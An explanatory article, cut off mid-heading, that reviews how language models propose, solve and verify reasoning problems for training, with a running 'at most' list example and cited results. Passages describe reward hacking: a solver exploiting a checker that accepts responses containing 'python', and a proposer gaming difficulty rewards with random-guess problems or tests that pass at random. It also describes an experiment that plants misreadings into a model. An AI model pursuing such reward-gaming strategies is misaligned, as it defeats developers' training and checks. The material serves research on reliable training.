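# Proposer and verifier agents for generating and checking reasoning problems with language models

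## Proposers, solvers and verifiers: the roles and what they check

Language models learn to reason partly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. People wrote the first large sets of such problems. In a proposer-verifier system, a language model (the proposer) writes the problems, and a verifier checks the problems, their answers, or models' attempted solutions. The verifier can be a second model, a copy of the first, or an ordinary program. Developers use the results to train models, to test them, and to pick the best of several answers.

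The main motive for generating problems with models is that good human-written ones are in short supply. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI and heard that one training task, meaning an instruction plus a grader that scores the result, usually costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Money may be the smaller obstacle, since several interviewees said the hard part was keeping quality up while producing more. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) also describes training data with checkable answers as scarce and expensive to curate. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say that good human problems get harder to find as the supply on the internet runs out. They generated more than 14,000 new finance questions from 340 expert-written ones, and training on the new questions raised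 a small model's score by 6.9 points on one financial test and 2.4 on another.

Testing also needs new problems, because strong models now solve nearly everything in the older fixed exams. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and solve the other models' problems, so that the exam gets harder as better models join. Choosing among answers needs no proposer, because the question comes from a user. A solver produces several candidate answers, and a verifier picks one. In the version that Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one.

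### The three roles

The proposer writes new problems, often with answers. The solver attempts them. The verifier accepts or rejects a problem, an answer or a full solution. Names vary between papers. The proposer is also called the challenger, conjecturer, questioner or author, and the verifier is also called the judge. A model verifier is a language model prompted or trained to judge. A program checker is ordinary software, such as a program that runs code, a test suite, or the checker for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line.

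One model can play several roles. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) serves as both proposer and solver under different prompts. As proposer, the model writes an optimisation problem in plain words, along with its mathematical form and working code. As solver, it is given only the plain words and has to reconstruct the mathematical form and code. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also use one model for both roles, with a program that runs code as the checker. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, start with three copies of one model. They train the proposer and solver separately and keep the third copy fixed to score the proposed problems. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge as well, and *G-Zero* (2026) pairs two separate models with no outside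 verifier. Training a model on problems written by itself or a copy of itself is usually called self-play.

Splitting a job into roles does not by itself make the errors in those roles independent. If a model misinterprets a phrase, it may well do so again when given a second prompt, and so may a fresh copy with the same weights.

Proposers and verifiers have separate origins. For the proposer, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one agent two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice set a task by carrying it out, and Bob had to repeat it or undo it. Bob lost reward for every step he took, while Alice earned reward in proportion to the extra time Bob needed beyond her own, so her best policy was to find the simplest task that Bob could not yet do. The experiments used grid mazes, simulated control problems and StarCraft,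 and *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) applied the scheme to robot arms. Alice's tasks were unlikely to be impossible because she had just done them herself, whereas a model can write a mathematics problem that has no solution. For the verifier, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write 8,500 school arithmetic problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, and trained a second model to predict which solutions reached the right answer. On new problems, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. With the smaller verifier, accuracy stopped improving at around 400 candidates and then fell, probably because a larger search finds more wrong solutions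 that the verifier scores highly.

### Sampling, reward and solve rate

A small problem can show how the roles work: "How many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 5?" The answer is 3, since the first three entries qualify. A model that misreads "at most" as "less than" counts only the first entry and answers 1. Any strong current model would get this right, but the mistake is a familiar one and readers can easily check every step.

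Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Sampling means running the model several times and keeping all the attempts. Suppose the model answers 3 in six of eight attempts at the list problem and 1 in the other two. A developer can choose 3 by majority vote, pass the attempts to a verifier, or use the spread of answers to estimate how hard the problem is for this model.

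Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on such attempts. The verifier compares each attempt with the answer key, the answer that counts as right for this problem, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. In the common algorithm GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group. The eight attempts described above have an average reward of 0.75, so each correct attempt gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75, before a rescaling step that some versions omit. Training uses no worked solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

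The average in that calculation is the solve rate, the share of a solver's sampled attempts that match the answer key:

solve rate = (number of attempts that match the key) / (number of attempts)

Here it is 6/8, or 0.75. When the solve rate is 0 or 1, every attempt equals the average, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In the *MagicBeanStalk* experiments, Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from widely used training sets and ran an open model, gpt-oss-120b, eight times on each. Only 12.2% had a mixed result. The model failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the rest every time. A solve rate from eight attempts is also a rough estimate. A solver that gets a problem right 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of getting all eight attempts right, so a perfect score does not prove that it can solve the problem every time.

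### Four questions behind "checking"

When a paper reports that a verifier checked its generated problems, the verifier may have checked whether each problem is well posed, whether the answer key is right, whether the difficulty is useful, or whether a particular solution is correct. Checking one of these may not settle the others.

A problem is well posed if its conditions are clear, consistent and sufficient to determine an answer. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* that no answer can be correct otherwise. Their procedure checks in turn for stray instructions, language errors, conditions that are impossible on their own (such as a negative area), conditions that contradict one another, and missing conditions. Experts found flaws in 848 of 2,147 model-written questions, most often a contradiction. However, the researchers had deliberately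 picked a set rich in flaws, and they saw under 30% in the raw output of general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. The list problem only just passes. It asks about entries in the list, so both 5s count, whereas "how many different numbers" would make the answer 2. If the question were "How many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most k?" and k were never given, the answer could be 0, 1, 3 or 4. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) lists this kind of deletion first among five ways to make a mathematics problem unanswerable while it still looks plausible. A solver can still guess a value for k and reply with confidence.

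A good problem can still have a wrong answer key. If the proposer reads "at most" as "less than", it will write the list problem correctly but record 1 as the answer. Training then penalizes the six attempts that answered 3 and rewards the two that answered 1. People also write wrong answer keys. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, were wrong.

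Unlike the two earlier checks, useful difficulty depends on the solver as well as the problem. The list problem has no flaws, but it is worthless for training a model that always answers 3. When Lu and colleagues raised the length limit on gpt-oss-120b's responses from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the share of problems that it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6% on a set from which they had removed most of the easy ones. Many of the problems that had seemed too hard only needed longer responses. Difficulty is also a poor substitute for the two earlier checks. With the wrong key of 1, the same eight attempts give a solve rate of 0.25 instead of 0.75, so the faulty problem looks harder, and a system that selects hard problems would choose it over the correct version. The version with the missing k can also look hard, because the solver has to guess and its answers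 vary.

The last thing to check is the solution itself. If the answer key is right, an attempt that ends in 3 passes and one that ends in 1 fails. But a solver that misread the question and counted the odd numbers would also arrive at 3, and a checker that compares only final answers would accept it. Cobbe and colleagues recognized in 2021 that some of their "correct" training solutions had reached the answer through flawed reasoning. Whether accepting such a solution counts as an error depends on what the developer wants from the check. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step, but it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement matches the intended problem, which again depends on how the problem is worded.

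*MathDuels* divides the checking between software and a verifier model. The software compares each solver's final answer with the author's key. If at least one solver disagrees with the key, the verifier receives the problem, the key and all the different answers with their reasoning. It decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and then picks the correct candidate, which replaces the key. The verifier rejected 11 of 570 problems. Problems were not filtered by difficulty, and about 39% of those that remained were solved by every model other than the author, so they can't help show which of these models is stronger. The design also misses mistakes that the author and all the solvers share, because the verifier never sees those problems. The verifier, GPT-5.4, was also one of the contestants. Xu and colleagues repeated the verification on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro,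 and the keep-or-drop decisions matched 97.5% of the time. This makes favouritism unlikely but can't rule out errors that both models make.

### True and false acceptance rates

Two numbers describe how well a verifier does on each of the yes-or-no questions. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct items that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that it accepts. If a verifier checks the eight attempts on the list problem and accepts five of the six with the correct answer, 3, and one of the two with the wrong answer, 1, its true acceptance rate is 5/6, about 83%, and its false acceptance rate is 50%. Both numbers are needed because a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect true acceptance rate.

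Checkers tend to differ in whether they reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Such programs can reject a correct answer because of how it is written, for instance by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. A model verifier on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Other model verifiers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones, so these figures apply only to this verifier on this set of problems.

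The reliability of an accepted answer also depends on the solver's accuracy. That model verifier has a true acceptance rate of 83.8% and a false acceptance rate of 33.6%. If the solver is right 75% of the time, about 88% of the accepted answers are correct. If the solver is right only 20% of the time, the figure drops to about 38%, because there are many more wrong answers for the verifier to let through. The verifier is therefore a worse filter on hard problems than on easy ones, even if its own two rates stay the same.

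In training, the difference between the two rates matters most. A correct attempt earns, on average, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one earns the false acceptance rate. Comparison within the group cancels whatever both have in common, so the learning signal shrinks in proportion to

J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate

For the model verifier above, J is about 0.5, so the signal is roughly half as strong as with a perfect checker. At J = 0 the solver learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. This holds only if the errors are random among the correct attempts and among the wrong ones. A solver in training can also learn to produce whatever triggers a false acceptance. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and the solver's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared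 with 85.6% with a clean checker.

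## Where the answer key comes from

Unlike most people who write mathematics problems, a proposer model may not know the answer to its own problem, and errors in the answer key make the solver's reward unreliable. The simplest way to get a key is to have the proposer write an answer along with each problem. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) argues against this. The proposer and solver usually start out as the same pretrained model, and in the paper's experiments they share one set of weights, so there is no reason to expect the proposer's answer to be more reliable than the solver's. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote short programs and stated what each one would print. Even on ordinary tasks unrelated to the mistakes under study, the stated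 output was wrong for 43% of the programs in one run and 41% in another.

Most systems therefore get the answer key another way. They run a program, call a proof checker, take the answer from a document, use the most common answer among the solver's attempts, or ask another model to judge.

### Running a program

In Absolute Zero, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, every task starts from a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program to produce the output.

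Suppose the program counts the entries in a list that are no larger than a limit, and the input is the list 3, 5, 5, 8 with the limit 5. Python returns 3. The system can hide one of these pieces from the solver, and the type of task depends on which piece it hides. In a deduction task, the solver is given the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it is given the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. The checker runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with the given output, rather than comparing the solver's input with the original, because several inputs may work. Here, the limits 6 and 7 also give 3.

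For induction tasks, the proposer receives a program from an earlier task and writes several new inputs and a short description in words. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also gets the hidden half right. Without the hidden pairs, it could pass by listing the answers it had seen.

A proposed program becomes a task only if it runs without an error, returns something, avoids certain packages that could damage the machine, and gives the same output on two runs. The last check removes most programs that depend on random numbers. Training can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The proposer then sees a few earlier tasks and has to write a different one. The solver attempts the new tasks, Python marks the attempts, and both roles' rewards update the same model. With a 7-billion-parameter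 coding model, this training raised the average score over a set of coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Mathematics improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code.

The answer key in such a system comes from running the program on the given input. For deduction and abduction, the key is unambiguous because the solver reads the program itself, not a description it could misread. For induction, the key is slightly less certain because nothing checks the proposer's plain-language description. The method works only for problems that someone can write as a program with a predictable output.

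### Proving that a solution is correct

If the task is to write a program, running it on a few inputs leaves the other inputs untested. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should recognize prime numbers but is tested only on whether 3 is prime. A program that answers "yes" for 3 and "no" for everything else passes this test.

Their system uses formal verification instead. The proposer writes a specification, a formal statement of what inputs a function may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function in the programming language Rust, together with hints for a proof. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, then tries to prove that the function meets the specification on every allowed input. The system has no stored answer because any program that meets the specification is correct.

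The loop begins with a set of existing specifications, 274 in the main experiment. A 3-billion-parameter solver makes ten attempts at each one, and Verus checks them. The system trains the original model on the verified solutions, at most one per problem. It then labels each specification as easy, medium, hard or impossible by the share of attempts that passed, shows the proposer twelve labelled examples, and asks for new specifications of a given difficulty. These join the pool and the next round starts. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all attempts, including those Verus rejected, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 65.6% to 31.8% on problems from the starting set, and from 25.3% to 11.3% and 16.2% to 7.8% on two other sets.

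Verus is sound, meaning that every program it accepts meets its specification, assuming Verus itself has no bugs. Its false acceptance rate is therefore zero, but its true acceptance rate is below 100% because it sometimes fails to prove a correct program. No general-purpose tool can avoid both accepting incorrect programs and rejecting correct ones. Because some rejected solutions may be correct, Wilf and colleagues train only on accepted solutions and do not penalize rejected ones.

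The specification itself gets a much weaker check. On average, only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed a test of whether they were well formed. The test ignores the function body, so it cannot show whether any program could do what the specification demands, although Wilf and colleagues describe it as also establishing logical consistency. An impossible demand does little harm, since no attempt will pass. Conditions that no input can satisfy are worse, because every program then meets the specification trivially and Verus will accept anything.

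Like Lean, Verus cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. A mismatch does not mislead the solver in this loop, because the solver is given only the formal statement, but it would cause difficulty if someone applied the method to problems stated in words.

### Taking the answer from a document

Most subjects have no proof checker, but they do have textbooks and web pages, and a model that can read one has an advantage over a model that cannot. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this advantage to make answer keys. One model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a multiple-choice or short free-answer question, taking the answer from the text. As solver, it attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage, and a program compares its attempts with the proposer's answer.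 The proposer receives a small penalty for badly formatted questions.

One of their examples shows how much the answer key depends on the document. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and explains that the Moon must look as large as the Sun for a solar eclipse to occur. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the text states. Much later, given the same passage, it invented a planet whose moon is as wide as ours and orbits at 374,000 km, and whose star is as wide as the Sun. It then asked how far away the star is if eclipses are perfect. The key is 149,600,000 km, the Earth–Sun distance from the passage.

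The document supports that number only as a fact about the Earth. It is the right answer to a question about an imaginary planet only if the proposer set up the proportion correctly. In this case the proposer did, since the exact calculation gives about 149,700,000 km and the key is the nearest of the four options. But the system only checked that the question had the right format. If the proposer had chosen a different orbit and kept the same key, the key would have been wrong even though the document was accurate.

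Documents did help in training. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.8 on eleven mathematics and general reasoning tests before training, 43.9 after training with documents, and 40.7 after training without them. This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from better keys, since documents also give the proposer more varied things to ask about.

A fixed collection may not cover a specialist subject well. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the open web instead. The system starts from the name of a field, such as physics, and builds a tree of increasingly narrow topics. It compares most new topic names with Wikipedia titles to remove invented ones, searches the web for the narrowest topics, and strips advertisements and menus from the pages it finds. From there the loop is much like SPICE's, with a rule-based filter for malformed or uncheckable questions. The system then returns more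 often to topics on which the solver sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

The results suggest that ordinary web pages can work roughly as well as a curated collection. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues reached an average of 43.1, compared with 41.8 for their own run of SPICE. On one of the other three models, SPICE scored higher, 25.2 to 24.5. They also ran R-Zero, which has no outside source of keys, and it scored 40.6, only 1.2 points below SPICE. Liu and colleagues had found a gap of 5.4 points between the same two methods on the same base model, so it is still uncertain how much documents help.

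### Letting the attempts vote

When no program, proof or document supplies the answer, the system can sample several attempts and use the most common answer as the key. Chen and colleagues do this for arithmetic and algebra, where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. Their proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems with linear equations, and writes a question without an answer. The solver makes four attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, where checking is easier than solving, the proposer writes five tests along with the problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction of those tests that its program passes.

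A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Not all of this gain was better reasoning, because a control that rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations. That accounts for most of the gain on equations but little of the gain on multiplication.

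A sample problem from the arithmetic runs shows how a vote can go wrong. The proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235. The correct answer is about 235.69. If most attempts drop the fraction in the same way, 235 becomes the answer key and training penalizes any attempt that gives the correct answer.

Voting makes the solver's more common answer more likely to become the key, which helps only if that answer is correct. Suppose that every attempt at the list problem ends in either 3 or 1. If the solver reads "at most" correctly in 70% of its attempts, a vote among nine attempts gives the right key about 90% of the time. If it reads the phrase correctly in only 40%, the vote gives the right key about 27% of the time, and adding more attempts lowers that figure further.

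*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds a full self-play loop around such votes. The proposer and the solver are separate copies of one base model and take turns training. While the proposer trains, the solver stays fixed and makes ten attempts at each new question. The most common answer becomes the key, and the proposer's reward is highest when about half of the attempts match it. Then the proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those for which three to seven of the solver's ten attempts gave the most common answer, and trains the solver to give that answer. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests by about 6.5 points.

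The answer keys got worse as training went on. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, 79% of the keys were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. One fixed version of the solver scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. A proposer that looks for questions on which the solver's answers disagree will keep selecting those where a vote among the answers is least reliable.

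The exact figures depend on the source of the reference answers. In an appendix that uses Gemini's labels, 71% of the keys for the 4-billion-parameter model were right in the first round, 56% in the second and 49% in the third. Both sets of labels show a steep fall, but their third-round figures differ by 14 points. In the same appendix, when a single model played both roles, its keys were less accurate from the start, falling from 63% right in the first round to 33% in the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

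The decline also occurs outside mathematics. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, whose estimated key accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. In the paper's own method, which doesn't use votes, a model writes a structured description of an image, a second component checks the description claim by claim, and fixed templates turn it into questions and compute the answers. The templates make no reasoning mistakes, but if the description gives the wrong colour for a mug and the checker misses it, the key will be wrong too.

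### Asking a model to judge

Some problems have no short answer that a program could compare with a key. For these, a system can have a model read and score each attempt instead. *J-Zero* trains such a judge alongside the proposer and the solver, with no starting data. In principle, such scoring works for any problem that can be put into words, including problems that call for an essay or explanation.

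A judge offers no guarantee beyond its true and false acceptance rates, and those may change as the solver learns which answers the judge accepts. Adding a second judge may not help much. Chauhan and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that when one model judge wrongly accepted answers during self-play, judges from other model families accepted them too.

### When the program contains the misreading

A program's output looks like one of the safest of these sources, and researchers often call a self-play loop "grounded" if its keys come from running code. Chauhan and colleagues tested which mistakes such a loop can remove. They needed mistakes whose correct answers they knew, so they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on wrong examples to plant two. One was the misreading from the list problem, where "at most" is taken to mean "less than". The other was counting from zero, so that "the 1st smallest" number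 in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 comes out as 5 instead of 3.

They then ran the same loop several times and changed the source of the key. In each round the model received 3,000 requests for tasks. It answered each one with a problem stated in a single sentence, a program that implements the sentence, and a particular input. As solver, it saw only the sentence and the input and made eight attempts. If between one and seven attempts matched the key, the model trained on one or two of the matching solutions. The key came from one of two places:

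- the output of the proposer's own program, or
- the output of a program written for the same sentence by the original model, as it was before the misreadings were planted.

A control run used the proposer's own program but left out problems about the two misread phrases. Chauhan and colleagues repeated everything with a strong and a weak version of the planting, and ran each version twice.

On test problems where the two readings lead to different answers, the model gave the "less than" answer after planting in 92% of attempts with the strong version and 75% with the weak one. The table shows the truth rate on these problems, which is the share of attempts with the correct answer.

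| Run | Before training | Proposer's own program, after 3 rounds | Control, after 3 rounds | Original model's program, after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The list problem shows why. The model writes "How many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 5?" and a program that counts the entries below 5. Python runs the program without error and returns 1. Suppose seven of the eight attempts answer 1 and one answers 3. If the key is 1, the model trains on the seven attempts that repeat the misreading. Given the same question, the original model writes a program that counts the entries up to and including 5. The key is then 3, and the model being trained uses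 the one correct attempt.

In the first round of one strong run, Chauhan and colleagues could check 431 problems of this kind, and the proposer's program gave the "less than" count on every one. They acknowledge that this was nearly guaranteed, because the planting had taught the model to write such programs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a model's real misreadings end up in its code, but it shows that running the code will not expose the ones that do.

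Running code did largely remove a different kind of mistake. Before any planting, Qwen3-4B-Base already made some errors about how Python behaves. For instance, it rounded 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number and gives 54. On test problems of this type, the model made the mistake in about 61% of its attempts. After three rounds with keys from running code, it did so in 4% of attempts in both runs. In two control runs without such problems, the figures were 37% and 56%. In these tasks, the solver could see the program and had to work out what it would print.

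Running a program is enough to produce the answer key when the problem is only to work out what the program does, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. But if a model misreads a problem stated in words and writes a program based on that misreading, running the program won't reveal the mistake. The coding problems in *Self-Questioning Language Models* have this weakness because the same proposer writes the problem and the tests. The same is true of the optimisation system in which one model writes a problem in words together with its mathematical form and code.

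### What it takes to correct a mistake

A good answer key was not enough. Chauhan and colleagues list three conditions that a problem must meet before training on it can directly correct a mistake.

First, the proposer has to write a problem on which the mistake changes the answer. "How many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 7?" would be useless, because the answer is 3 on both readings. The key then has to be correct and differ from the mistaken answer. Finally, the solver has to reach the correct answer at least once in its eight attempts, or there is no correct solution to train on.

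This last condition slowed progress even with the better key. In the first round of the strong run that later improved most, the proposer wrote 461 problems about "at most", but only 9 entered training. As the misreading weakened, more entered (38 in the next round and 76 in the one after), and after six rounds the truth rate had reached 0.88. The habit of counting from zero was harder to correct. The model made this mistake in nearly every attempt, so only one problem entered training in the first round, although the key was right for 395 of 428. Six rounds reduced the mistake only from 100% of attempts to 96%. Reinforcement learning also gets no useful signal from a problem when a whole group of attempts fails.

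These counts are a poor guide to how fast a mistake will go away. The run that started with 9 admitted problems improved more than the runs that started with 17 to 31.

### New mistakes in place of old ones

Some of the corrected models had not learned what "at most" means. The model with the planted misreading would usually answer correctly that three numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 7. After the correction, models increasingly gave answers to such questions that were too high, as if they had also counted the 8. In one recorded attempt, the model listed 17 among the prices that are at most 16.

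Chauhan and colleagues measured this on problems where the limit does not appear in the list. In the run that improved most, the share of attempts with an answer above the true count rose from 7% before training to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. This share rose in all four runs with the better key. A developer who tested only problems where the old misreading gives a wrong answer would have seen nearly complete success.

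The training problems probably explain this. In the runs with the better key, the proposer wrote 10,924 problems about "at most", and the limit was missing from the list in only 4 of them, so the corrections amounted to "count the 5s too". A rule such as "count up to the nearest entry at or above the limit" fits those corrections as well as the true meaning does. Some training solutions used the wrong rule. Of the 840 that the researchers could analyse, 95 listed a number above the limit and still reached the key's answer, and the loop accepted them because it compared only final answers. The planting examples also always had the limit in the list, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

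Chauhan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of asking the proposer for lists that leave out the limit, but it did not write a single one in the 2,061 problems they could check. It kept the limit in the list and often changed the sentence instead, with clauses such as "the cap value itself does not count". For the list problem, that would give "How many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 5, if 5 itself does not count?" The correct answer is now 1, which the original model's program returns, so a key meant to correct the misreading rewards it. An independent key does not prevent this error when the question's meaning has changed. The original model followed the request in 27% of its own problems, so the planting caused the complete failure, but the original model also rewrote many of the sentences.

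All of these results come from one small model. The effect went in the same direction in all four main runs, but the truth rate after three rounds ranged from 0.23 to 0.58, and several of the more detailed findings come from a single run. The planted misreadings were also probably more uniform than natural ones.

The better key came from the original model, which the researchers had saved before planting the mistake. A developer would not normally have a model known to be unaffected by the planting, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound. They did not try a key writer from another model family. Even the original model sometimes made one of the mistakes. When it wrote programs for "the k-th smallest", it counted from zero on 5% to 8% of the problems from the strong runs and on 26% to 34% of those from the weak runs.

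## Rewarding the proposer for useful difficulty

A problem with a correct answer key is not necessarily useful, and an untrained proposer may write many problems that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong. Many self-play systems therefore train the proposer too, with a reward that depends on the solve rate s. Computing this reward takes little extra work because the solver usually has to attempt the problems anyway. The reward also adapts as the solver improves, because the proposer is no longer rewarded for problems the solver has mastered.

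### Three reward formulas

Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − s if some of the solver's attempts succeed and others fail, where s is the fraction that succeed. The reward is 0 if all succeed or all fail. If two of eight attempts succeed, for example, the reward is 0.75. *CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a different kind of reward and uses this formula as its baseline.

R-Zero's reward is highest when s is one half. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward 1 − |2s − 1|, which has the same peak, for tasks in simulated households and apps. The mathematical case for one half is that when each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, the variance of rewards within a group of attempts is s(1 − s), which is largest at that point. The solver then has the most contrast between successful and failed attempts to learn from.

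In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward. The proposer earns 0 if the solver's answers are all the same or all different, and 1 otherwise. For coding problems, it earns 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of the tests.

The table compares the formulas for eight attempts. When the key comes from a vote, as in R-Zero and *Self-Questioning Language Models*, one match in eight means all eight answers differ.

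| Attempts that match the key | 1 − s, zero at the extremes | Peak at one half | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas differ most on hard problems. Absolute Zero's formula gives nearly its maximum reward when one in eight attempts succeeds. That makes sense when Python supplies the answer key, but when the key comes from a vote among the attempts, an answer that only one attempt gave is hardly reliable enough to use.

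### Earning the reward with a guessing game

All these formulas measure how often the solver fails, not why. The faulty version of the list problem, for example, never gives the value of k. If the proposer picks the key at random from the four possible answers (0, 1, 3 or 4) and the solver guesses evenly among them, the solver has a one in four chance of matching the key.

If the solver has to guess one of n numbers, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/n. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's formula pays on average

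(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second subtracts the reward for groups in which all eight attempts fail. The average reward is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 for n = 4, and 0.875 − 0.344, or about 0.53, for n = 8.

Four numbers is almost exactly the best choice, because the expression peaks at p ≈ 0.26, where it is also 0.65 to two decimal places. Even the most instructive problem therefore cannot earn noticeably more on average. The reward for an instructive problem also falls as the solver learns from it, whereas training cannot improve the odds of guessing a random number. The reward would therefore not push a proposer that found this trick to abandon it. The other two formulas have the same weakness. A coin-toss problem earns an average of about 0.73 under the formula that peaks at one half, and about 0.99 under the all-or-nothing reward.

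The trick needs a solver that varies its guesses. If the solver always answered 3, every group of answers would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and the proposer would earn nothing. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary problems. When they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, its attempts became nearly identical and most solve rates moved to 0 or 1. The proposer then had almost no reward to learn from, and the system did no better than CISPO without a proposer.

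### Tests that pass at random

A check for missing conditions would catch the problem that omits k, but a proposer with more freedom can better hide the need to guess. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one model both to break real software and to repair it. As proposer, the model removes or reverts code and supplies tests that the broken program fails. As solver, it must make those tests pass. The proposer earns −1 for a bug that fails a set of automatic checks. For a valid bug, it earns −0.8 if the solve rate s is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

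For valid bugs, this reward equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. The solve rate that maximizes the proposer's expected reward is therefore the same, about 0.26 with eight attempts (Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2).

They argue that a capable enough proposer could hold the solve rate at the ideal level forever. Its dominant strategy, meaning the one that works best whatever the solver does, would be to write a test that ignores the solver's work and passes at random with the ideal probability. Requiring the test to give the same result every time it runs on the same code would not prevent this, because the test could derive its "random" number from the text of that code. Different attempts would still pass or fail by chance.

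If the developer fixes the tests in advance, the proposer could put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the code until the solver cannot find it, which again leaves the solver guessing. Wei and colleagues concede that this version is not strictly dominant, since the solver could make the program even worse, but it has no incentive to.

This is an argument about what could happen, and Wei and colleagues think that even a very capable proposer might not find such a strategy if it did not know how its training worked. They still recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and basing its problems on varied real code or documents, so that it never reaches its best strategy. This goes against the usual appeal of self-play, which is that more of it keeps producing a better player, as in chess.

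### How much the difficulty reward adds

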